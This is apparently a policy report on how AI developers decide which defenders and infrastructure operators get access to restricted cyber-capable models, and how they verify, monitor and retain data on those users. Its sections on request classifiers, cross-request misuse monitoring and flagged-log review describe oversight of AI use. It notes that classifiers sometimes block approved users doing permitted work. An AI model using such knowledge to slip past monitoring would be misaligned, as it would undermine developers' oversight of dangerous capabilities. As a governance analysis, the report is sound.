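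### Criticality and maturity

Research on differential access rates applicants on two measures, criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, either because others rely on its software and security services or because it keeps an essential service running. Maturity is whether the organisation can both use the model effectively and keep it secure. Some applicants may be able to do only one of these. A regional bank might protect its network well but have no engineer free to learn a new tool, while a start-up might learn the tool quickly but keep the password in a shared document.

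Before comparing applicants, the developer checks that each one meets some baseline criteria. The applicant should have:

- reasonable security and no history of malicious behaviour
- no major regulatory violations, and a record of meeting existing security standards
- a way to oversee how its staff use AI and to respond to threats
- a record of resolving past security incidents

The developer then uses additional criteria to help choose among the applicants that pass. To judge criticality, it considers market share, the number of users and countries served, how many businesses and governments trust the organisation with security-sensitive work, and what else would fail if an attacker took over the organisation. To judge maturity, it looks for staff who know AI, outside audits and certificates, internal rules on AI use, and legal duties with penalties for careless handling. Membership of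 an ISAC also helps an applicant, because it suggests the organisation shares what it learns. The developer also checks the applicant's location, owners and suppliers for ties to hostile countries.

These criteria suit large companies better than utilities. A small waterworks has a negligible share of any national market, yet its customers can't switch to another supplier. Much of the evidence for maturity is paperwork, which an organisation with a compliance department will have ready, so a small operator with one careful engineer and no certificates will look less mature than it is.

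### Three groups of defenders

Three groups get priority under this scheme. Organisations that rate low on both measures, such as most small businesses, wait for general release.

| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, national cyber agencies | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many power and water companies | First, with extra support |
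| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent researchers, bug-bounty hunters, universities | Second |

Keystone defenders have the money and commercial motive to adopt AI anyway, so early access mostly brings forward work they would have done later. That can still be very valuable. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't get the model. Relative to those firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures, with about 36 extra per firm per month. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra discoveries did not overwhelm their repair teams. This result may not carry over to utilities and hospitals, which have much smaller repair teams.

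Force multipliers are people and institutions that find flaws in other people's software. They are numerous and scattered, which makes them hard to supervise, and they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous. Mosk's results suggest they can help even without the model. Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They had moved to software the model hadn't reached. The move helps a utility only if it includes the software that runs the utility's equipment.

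The same research that gives priority to low-maturity critical actors also recommends admitting only organisations that meet the baseline, which includes being able to adopt the tool. Many of these actors would fail that test, because the group is defined by its inability to adopt the tool. A developer that wants to help them must either raise their maturity, by paying for training and engineers, or give the model to somebody who can use it on their behalf.

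### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

Anthropic chose Glasswing's June members by looking at their codebases (all the source code an organisation maintains). It said that a successful attack on any member's codebase "could be catastrophic". It estimated that, for most members, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it made the estimate. Since the figure did not apply to every member, it was not a strict entry requirement.

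As a rule for choosing members, the 100-million estimate favours companies whose software is very widely used. It measures how many people an attack would affect but not how badly, so it would count a leak of 100 million passwords but not an attack that stopped dialysis across one county. Most operators would miss out because they maintain little code of their own. Small suppliers would also miss out. For example, a company whose controllers dose chlorine at a few hundred small waterworks, serving two million people in total, would fall far short of 100 million even though nobody else could fix its code.

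OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from April 2026, argued against limiting powerful AI models to a very small number of approved partners. It gave priority to companies whose work could protect "thousands or millions of downstream users", and put finance first among sectors. OpenAI judged that many smaller hospitals and water utilities couldn't run the models themselves, so it planned to reach them through security companies, sector organisations and government-supported programmes.

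OpenAI's $1 billion programme, announced in September, gives priority to water systems, grid operators and others with few resources. This favours organisations that would struggle to pay. It does less for equipment suppliers, which may be well funded, and, because it starts in the United States, for operators in other countries. OpenAI does not name hospitals among its priorities, although it mentions health systems elsewhere in the announcement and many rural hospitals could apply as nonprofits.

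The smallest operators may miss out on this programme as well, because they have to ask for help. In its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI asks what the organisation protects and how credits could help it find and fix vulnerabilities. A waterworks without a security specialist may not know the answer. OpenAI also warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. The participants at OpenAI's second meeting for utilities together served more than half of the US population, which suggests that large utilities were well represented.

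Anthropic was rationing a restricted model, while OpenAI was rationing money and support, so their rules are not direct alternatives. Anthropic also has a scheme based on need. StateScoop reported that the company had set aside up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, and there might be further places for large local bodies, including special districts that support power and water. The full $15 million would cover 150 governments if each received the maximum.

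Since October, Anthropic has also selected organisations by the kind of work they do. Its terms put most infrastructure operators in the Defense Access tier, which covers work such as responding to intrusions and confirming that reported flaws are real. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams authorised to stage attacks on systems such as power grids. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, but existing Glasswing members move into the top tier anyway. This gives companies that Anthropic picked in April for the reach of their software an advantage over newcomers, who must pass an in-depth review in which the US government takes part.

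Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so waiting for access to the model is less of a problem for an ordinary utility than it was in June. The scarcer resources are now money, places in the top tier and people who can help.

### Admitting the operator or its supplier

A water utility usually can't change the software in its controllers, because it gets the finished program without the source code. A model can still search the finished program for flaws, and Anthropic listed such testing among Glasswing's expected uses. OpenAI's rules for Trusted Access let a user test systems it operates as well as those it owns, though the supplier's licence may forbid reverse-engineering the software. If the utility finds a flaw, it has to tell the supplier and wait for a fix.

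For flaws in code, the supplier should nearly always get access before the operator, because the supplier can search its own source code, write one fix and send it to every customer. If a hundred utilities use the same controller, they then don't each have to find the same flaw. Attackers also target suppliers, as in the Dragonfly campaign of 2015 to 2018, when they exploited software flaws at less secure suppliers to reach energy companies.

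Patches don't fix mistakes in how an operator has set up its equipment, though. The attackers who struck Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, in 2021 got in through a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity, and exploited no major software flaw. Attackers on Israeli water systems in 2020 found remote controls exposed to the internet behind weak logins. Using Mythos to search the suppliers' code for flaws would not have prevented either attack.

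Suppliers could help with new installations by shipping equipment that doesn't accept default passwords and keeps remote access off until the customer asks for it. But a controller connected to the internet ten years ago will stay connected until somebody notices. These attacks also happened before models could find flaws easily. As flaws in code become easier to find, attackers may rely on them more, which would make giving suppliers access to these models more valuable than the older cases suggest.

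Operators can fix their settings without using a restricted model's most dangerous abilities. They first need a list of every device on the network and a warning when the office network has an unexpected connection to the pumps. A model can help with both without writing an exploit.

If an operator has no one to act on the results, a developer can admit the companies that already work at its sites. These include integrators, which install and configure control equipment, and managed security firms, which monitor their customers' networks around the clock. Under Anthropic's terms, such a firm can apply to offer a managed service, in which its own staff use the model and the customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic must approve each service separately and aims to do so in about a week. One approved integrator could check the settings of dozens of utilities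 that would never have applied themselves.

A sensible programme needs both the integrator and the supplier, because the integrator can't repair the controller's code and the supplier may never see the utility's network. It also needs the operator to give the integrator permission and decide when the pumps can stop.

### Ranking four applicants

The choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose four organisations apply: a manufacturer of control systems, a large electric utility, a rural hospital and a water utility that serves 5,000 people. The reach rule, modelled on Anthropic's estimate, ranks them by how many people an attack could affect. The need rule, modelled on OpenAI's September programme, ranks them by how badly they lack money and security staff. The scores below are invented, and so are the numbers of people, except the water utility's 5,000.

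| Applicant | People affected | Need (0–10) | Maturity (0–10) | Rank by reach | Rank by need | Need × maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-system manufacturer | 120 million | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Large electric utility | 6 million | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Rural hospital | 40,000 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Water utility | 5,000 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The two rules rank the applicants in exactly opposite orders. With other scores, the reversal could be only partial, but some conflict is likely because organisations with great reach tend to have money. Only the manufacturer reaches more than 100 million people. If the reach rule counted only attacks on code that the applicant maintains, the other three applicants would score close to zero.

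The last column multiplies need by maturity, because access does little for an organisation that can't use it. The water utility falls from first place to joint last. If a managed security firm did the work for both small operators, their maturity scores would rise to 5. The water utility would then score 45 and the hospital 40, well ahead of the other two. In this example, the firm's help makes access five times as valuable to the water utility, while more credits alone would add almost nothing.

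A developer with only two places could give one to the manufacturer and the other to the security firm. The manufacturer's patches would help both utilities if they use its controllers, but not the hospital, which buys its records system and medical devices elsewhere. The hospital would depend on the security firm and on suppliers that aren't among the four. The electric utility has its own security team and could apply for an ordinary tier.

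This is probably better than filling both places from either rule's ranking. The reach rule would give the second place to the electric utility, which needs it least of the three operators. The need rule would give both places to organisations that can't yet use the model and leave out the only applicant that can repair the controllers.

### Which organisations are known to have access

Anthropic named its launch partners in April but not the 40 or more other organisations it admitted at the same time. It also did not name the roughly 150 it admitted in June. Some members have identified themselves, including IBM, which announced in May that it had joined, and the identity-software company Okta, which has confirmed that it takes part.

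Other names come from the press. The Financial Times report that named NATO and ENISA also listed Samsung, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the phone company SK Telecom, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens*. The same report gave 14 countries besides the United States:

- in Europe, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- elsewhere, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea

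None of the organisations named is a power company, a water utility or a hospital. Anthropic's own statement is therefore the only public evidence that the June group covered those sectors, and the public can't tell how many of the members from those sectors are operators and how many are suppliers. A "healthcare" member, for example, could be a hospital chain or a company that makes billing software.

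Anthropic is withholding the list of members for security reasons, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to Power Grids, Hospitals, and Water Systems*. Hackers could use the list to work out whose accounts are worth stealing. The technology analyst Carmi Levy, quoted by ComplexDiscovery, thought the expansion itself signalled a larger pool of targets to attackers. Similarly, OpenAI has named many of the security companies that build its models into their products, but gives only a total for the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that use Daybreak.

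### Fairness, competition and secrecy

Critics' first objection is that AI companies choose who gets access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model makes the benefit to defenders narrow and "dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions". It prefers verifying defenders and admitting them more widely. The companies also have money at stake. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most dangerous models and still sell them, at a time when both were considering going public. Anthropic filed confidentially for its public offering the day before it expanded Glasswing. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic favoured good customers, and the timing doesn't show that it did.

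Anthropic could reply that its members' patches also protect organisations without access to the model, and Mosk's evidence gives this some support. Before the launch, attackers typically exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' published flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes. The reply is also weakest for organisations with the oldest and most specialised equipment, because a patch to Windows doesn't fix flaws in a pump controller.

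Excluding companies by nationality raises another fairness problem. Before Glasswing began, Anthropic's terms already excluded Chinese and Russian companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky. Mosk concludes that restricted release makes software security unequal between firms in different countries. There is a clear reason to keep an attack tool from companies that a hostile government could pressure, but excluding them also affects their customers. A hospital in Spain or Canada may well use Lenovo computers, and it has to rely on a supplier that can't join. More independent researchers turned their attention to Chinese products after the launch, which may partly offset this disadvantage.

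Countries friendly to the United States worry that access could depend on decisions they have no part in. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) urges the governments of countries that produce frontier models to encourage schemes that preserve or prioritise access for allied defenders, including national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. None of the 14 countries reported for Glasswing is in Africa or Latin America. A rule that selects organisations by how widely their code is used will tend to produce such a list, because the big software suppliers are concentrated in a few rich countries.

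The competition objection is that early access gives members a head start over their rivals as well as over attackers. In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, an article for the competition-policy publication ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argues that the programme could break antitrust law in two ways. First, powerful companies share technical data and best practices privately, and US authorities have said that exchanging information can be illegal even without price-fixing. Second, courts might find that companies are acting together to shut others out, which is called a concerted refusal to deal. Singh wants regulators to oversee the programme.

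The concerted-refusal argument looks weaker, since it requires an agreement among companies, and Anthropic says that it chose the members itself. It admitted Google, a direct competitor in AI. Outsiders have also been able to apply for Mythos since October, so access is less exclusive than it was when Singh wrote. The worry about a commercial head start is harder to dismiss. A security company with early access can build products that its rivals can't match, and its customers may stay after the rivals catch up. ComplexDiscovery suggests that insurers might also start asking applicants about access to Mythos, in which case a hospital outside the programme could pay more for cover.

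These objections are harder to settle without a public list of members, because outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic applied its own criteria or whether members gained at their rivals' expense. Tech Jack Solutions adds that Anthropic has published no document on how it decides when to disclose flaws in critical infrastructure. Withholding names for security is reasonable for a small utility, since publicity could attract attackers and would bring little benefit. The argument is less persuasive for large suppliers, because Anthropic itself named the organisations most attractive to attackers in April, and IBM and Okta evidently thought the publicity worth the risk.

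A developer could answer much of the criticism without publishing names. It could report how many members it has in each sector and country, how many are operators and how many are suppliers, how large they are, and how many applicants it turned down and why. It could also show the full list to an outside auditor. Researchers on differential access suggest letting a third party run admissions, especially where an applicant competes with the developer. Anthropic raised a similar possibility at Glasswing's launch, saying an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term.

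A hospital or utility can ask the makers of its equipment whether their code has been checked and when the fixes will arrive. It needs this information rather than a full list of Glasswing's members, and it can require an answer before its next purchase.

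## Admitting users and monitoring their work

A developer has to check that each applicant is what it claims to be, and later that the applicant's staff use the model only for the work they described. For example, an imaginary power company with a dozen security staff wants a model's help to confirm reported flaws and investigate break-ins. It can use Anthropic's public models without special access to review code, help patch known flaws and sort security alerts. But the safety classifiers may block the model from confirming that a flaw is exploitable, so the company applies to an access programme.

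### What the tiers unlock

OpenAI's original scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments, adults applying for themselves | Triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
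| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit validation, vulnerability research, authorised attacks on one's own systems | Adds newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Blue | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | The same |
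| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | The same |

Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI varies both. The difference between Blue and Red is large for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses most requests of this kind. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for the power company's everyday work.

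Some uses are banned in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion and election interference. A team with Specialized Access may therefore test whether an attacker could reach a grid's breakers, but presumably must stop before it damages anything. OpenAI forbids compromising any system without permission, or going beyond the permission given. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems, even for approved users.

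Anthropic's programme is free to join, as the company said in July, but members need a paid plan and pay for their use of the models. OpenAI's clearest published discount is for US public bodies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified federal, state, local or tribal government entity gets Blue at half the standard commercial price until the end of 2028. These entities can also ask for Red, but at full price. A city-owned water utility would probably qualify as part of local government, while an investor-owned power company would not. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase can secure Daybreak access.

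### Proving identity, employment and authority

An administrator of the power company's account must submit the application. Anthropic asks this person for a government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and the company's legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, runs the identity check, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic will use the data only to confirm who someone is. OpenAI also uses Persona. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check, after which OpenAI itself reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable.

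Anthropic leaves most employment checks to the employer. Once Anthropic has approved a company, the company's administrator can add colleagues without a new application. For the two upper tiers, the company must attest that it carries out background checks, and it can add only members of the team named in its application. Leaving checks to the employer saves time, but Anthropic then depends on the employer to notice when someone changes jobs or leaves.

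Proof of authority matters most in the tiers that allow attacks. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of a real security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug-bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. An infrastructure operator can instead cite a security obligation in its sector, but must also show that it is listed in the sector's registry. The team must also show its competence through professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

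Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply for this tier themselves, rather than have the companies that hire them apply on their behalf. Small firms without a recognised accreditation can qualify if they have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers, among other conditions. The one-year rule makes it harder to set up a fake company just to get the model.

These checks can't establish that every later test is lawful. If a contractor owns the remote-access system that connects to the power company's substation controllers, the company also needs the contractor's permission. Anthropic asks the customer to confirm that a responsible person authorises each test, so it relies on the customer to be honest and on its own monitoring to catch a false claim.

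Approval takes longer in the upper tiers than in Defense Access. Anthropic aims to review Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand. A company that qualifies for a lower tier gets access to that tier while it waits for the higher one. Access to Mythos through a cloud provider may take about five more business days.

Some of the rules are not public. OpenAI says that its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* quoted OpenAI in April as wanting to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access", but a rejected applicant can't tell whether OpenAI has succeeded. Anthropic is more open about its reasons for refusal, which include a main business outside defence, a legal environment in which someone could compel access, and work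 that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. It doesn't say how it weighs these factors, or what standard the US government applies when it helps to review Specialized Access.

### Securing and switching on the account

A thief who steals an approved user's login also gets the relaxed safeguards, so Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for Defense Access. From 15 December 2026 it must be phishing-resistant, meaning that a fake login page can't capture the second proof. Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use the model, because anyone who copies a key can use it. Until the phase-out is complete, Defense Access members must replace their keys at least every seven days.

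The upper tiers also require company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices and single sign-on, which puts all logins under one company-run system. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Red. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Individuals with Blue must have a physical security key.

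A power company with its own security team should be able to manage most of this. At a small water utility, where two operators may share one old computer, even the basic conditions could require new equipment and habits. Those improvements would also protect the utility against attackers who don't use AI.

Approval alone often doesn't turn on the access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the relaxed safeguards apply only in workspaces the administrator selects. The power company can therefore apply them to its security team and leave everyone else on the normal model. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. Every administrator in the console counts towards the limit, so 20 testers and 5 administrators would fill a Specialized allocation. Appointing a sixth administrator would then remove access from every workspace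 until the company was back within the limit.

OpenAI also leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it. It recommends a narrow first job, such as one code repository or one set of alerts, with a named person to run the work and another to review it. For safety, it advises keeping the model away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, stating exactly which systems the model may access, and checking its riskier actions before it takes them. The power company could start by testing the model on a copy of a controller's software on an isolated machine. The company could then see how often the model makes mistakes before deciding whether to give it access to a live substation.

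### What the approval allows

An approval covers only the uses described in the application. Anthropic's September email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) limited a customer to the uses the customer had described and reserved the company's right to narrow or revoke access if the work went beyond them. The approval also covered only one account organisation. If the power company's parent group runs a gas business on a separate account, the gas business has to apply separately.

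Internal use covers work on a company's own code, products and infrastructure, and on flaws it finds independently and reports to the supplier. A power company would need separate approval to test a neighbouring utility's network, even as a favour, because that is work for someone else.

Confidentiality clauses can stop an operator from warning others. Project Glasswing's original terms restricted what partners could share about their findings, partly because of fears that disclosure would make partners targets. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had told Anthropic that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic announced revised terms on 18 May, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Project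 Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may share findings with other security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to responsible-disclosure norms.

The change was right, because a flaw in a common pump controller affects every utility that uses it. A utility outside Glasswing can't protect itself from a flaw that members know about but aren't allowed to disclose. Warnings can tip off attackers, which is a reason to choose their timing and recipients carefully, but not to forbid them.

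### What the developer records and who reads it

Developers use classifiers that check each request as it arrives and can block it. These classifiers still sometimes block approved users doing permitted work. Developers also use automated systems that look for patterns across many requests. For example, a hundred questions about a login system from several accounts could be part of an espionage campaign, even though a single question may be harmless. These systems can also spot a stolen account by its unusual activity.

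The second kind of monitoring needs stored data. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. This includes data from business customers who previously had zero data retention, which means the developer keeps nothing after processing a request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default none of the company's staff can read these conversations. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

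The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention for all members without an exemption, and people review flags by default. Security work probably triggers more flags than ordinary office work, because proof that an exploit works resembles an attack. A customer's most sensitive findings may therefore be among the records that Anthropic's staff are most likely to read and that the company keeps longest.

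OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval, so joining Daybreak doesn't give a customer zero data retention. OpenAI advises organisations that need zero data retention to arrange it for the exact account they will use, and to confirm that it applies before they start work.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

A month of the power company's prompts could contain network diagrams, controller settings and a list of unfixed flaws. If the company must wait six months for a planned shutdown to install patches, those flaws will still be open when Anthropic deletes the log. Anyone who stole the log could exploit them immediately. The company may also have a legal duty to protect details of its control systems, and a hospital has similar duties for patient records that end up in a prompt.

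The developer also has good reasons to monitor, because it can't rely on customers to report their own misuse, and a customer whose account has been hacked may not know. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the retention rule had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and attributed this to privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That explanation is too broad, since the regulation can allow a supplier to store personal data under a suitable contract, but many regulated organisations have made stricter promises.

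OpenAI and Anthropic now offer arrangements in which automated systems monitor users' work without showing it to the developer's staff. OpenAI previewed its version in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, soon afterwards.

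| Arrangement | Where the prompts and answers stay | Who can read flagged material |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, normally for 30 days | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's retention exemption | Nowhere, once the model has answered | Nobody, because there is no stored copy |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage and fully automated review | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |
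| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff |

Under Private Safety Processing, an automated system compares related requests and sends OpenAI a short signal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company sees the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share more, for example to appeal against a penalty. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally have to set up Private Safety Processing.

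Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company designed with more than 100 customers in healthcare, finance and other industries. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. It was due to become broadly available in the autumn, but the Cyber Verification Program's current terms still describe it as upcoming. In the meantime, organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models internally without retention. A utility without an exemption must accept the 30-day retention period or wait for the new system.

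Storing the logs in its own cloud account suits the power company, which can have its own staff read the alerts. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. A water utility without a security specialist would have nobody to act on a warning about a stolen account. Customer review is also weak against a dishonest insider, who might be the person reading the alerts. The alerts should therefore go to someone who doesn't use the model, and a small utility may be safer with standard retention if its legal duties allow it.

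Operators can also disclose sensitive information in application forms and error reports. OpenAI tells applicants for subsidised Daybreak credits not to include vulnerabilities or confidential information in the form. It advises users reporting a wrongly blocked request to send the error message, the request number and a redacted description of the task.

### Losing access and appealing

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected organisation can keep any lower tier of access it already has and can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. OpenAI lets some applicants repeat a failed verification. Neither company's programme pages describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

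People can lose access without having misused anything. OpenAI withdraws it from individuals who turn off the required account security. To regain access, they must turn the security back on and verify themselves again, and OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI also removed access from individual Blue accounts affected by a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked the users to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would be approved.

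In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user said they lost Blue a day after getting it, with no explanation. The thread doesn't establish whether an error by OpenAI was the cause. The complaints are about individual accounts, and organisations go through a different process.

The worst time for a power company to lose access to the model is during an attack. The company shouldn't build its emergency plan around one person's account, and it should practise investigating a break-in without the model. It should also record who authorised each test and why, because that record is its best evidence if an automated system mistakes the company's testing for an attack.

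### Access through a security firm

Many hospitals and water utilities will never complete any of these steps, because a security firm will use the model on their behalf. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers are for internal work only, so a firm that wants to use the models for customers has to join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI launched in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that approved organisations had until then mainly used the models for their own work.

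OpenAI lets partners offer managed services or product integrations, in which the partner builds limited functions into a tool its customers already use. OpenAI's engineers help the partner build and test the safeguards before launch. Depending on the job, these can include identity checks, a defined scope for testing, logging and human oversight.

Anthropic has similar categories but stricter published limits. It accepts applications for managed services and for a "constrained product", in which customers can use a defensive tool but can't give the model instructions or see its raw output. It doesn't yet allow products that let customers do either. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes hospitals and utilities getting help from Mythos 5 this way, through the threat-detection and incident-response tools of Anthropic's partners.

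The firm answers to the developer for misuse. For each service, Anthropic requires a security contact and the name of the company officer who approves the service. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. The hospital or utility has no such agreement with the developer, so it depends on its contract with the firm. Neither developer explains on its programme pages who would pay if a partner's test stopped a pump or exposed patient records.

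Confidentiality also becomes harder to protect, because the firm sees the customer's code and findings and the developer may store them too. Anthropic requires data retention for constrained products, and its exemption for other members covers internal use only. If a hospital hired an exempt firm, Anthropic would therefore still log the hospital's data, even though the firm can keep its own data out of the logs.

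Before signing a contract, the hospital or utility should ask the firm which developer's model it uses, whether the developer has approved this particular service, where prompts are sent and how long they are kept, and who reads the alerts. The contract should name the systems the firm may test and the hours when it may test them, and give someone on site the power to stop the work. It should also require the firm to report any suspension of its access immediately, because the customer could not otherwise know that the service had stopped.

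## What governments decide

Developers run the access programmes, but since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets the strongest models. It does this through Executive Order 14409, under which developers can choose to cooperate, and through export controls, which they must obey. An operator that has passed all of a developer's checks can therefore still lose its model because of a government decision, as every user of Mythos 5 did in June.

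### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, the day Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to power, water and healthcare organisations. Section 2 deals mostly with defending existing systems, and section 3 with new models.

Section 3 applies to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The director first consults other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps operators defend themselves. The tests are also classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn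 that its model qualifies without finding out how the NSA tested it.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, vetted defenders also wait during this period, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. In the earlier example, an equipment supplier needed six months from launch to finish its repairs. If a government review delays the launch by a month but an equivalent open-weight model still arrives on the same date, a supplier that would have finished just in time finishes a month late. Earlier drafts of the order set the period at 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation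 factions.

The order leaves a later framework to limit what the government may do with a model during those 30 days. These limits matter because the NSA also attacks foreign networks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the agency use Mythos against adversaries. The order doesn't settle whether the NSA could spend the review period finding flaws to use in its own operations, or whether it would have to tell the suppliers about them.

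Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access. One stated purpose is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which should favour operators and their suppliers. But A&O Shearman points out that the order contains no selection criteria, and advises infrastructure companies to approach the agencies early if they want a place. Large companies with lobbyists can do that far more easily than a town waterworks. It is also hard to choose partners without favouring some companies over others, especially among security companies that compete for the same customers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order nevertheless says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

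Section 3 doesn't authorise officials to require a licence, advance clearance or permit for releasing a model. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue over a review that ran past 30 days, nor could a rural hospital use it to demand help.

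### What CISA has promised small operators

Section 2 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance, some of which should make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The section also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

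On 3 June CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would issue a binding directive by the end of the week and give partners "specific artificial intelligence access" within days, according to Smalley, in *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*. The directive was to focus partly on managing vulnerabilities. Such directives bind only federal civilian agencies, so a hospital or utility might copy the practices but wouldn't get any money or staff from them.

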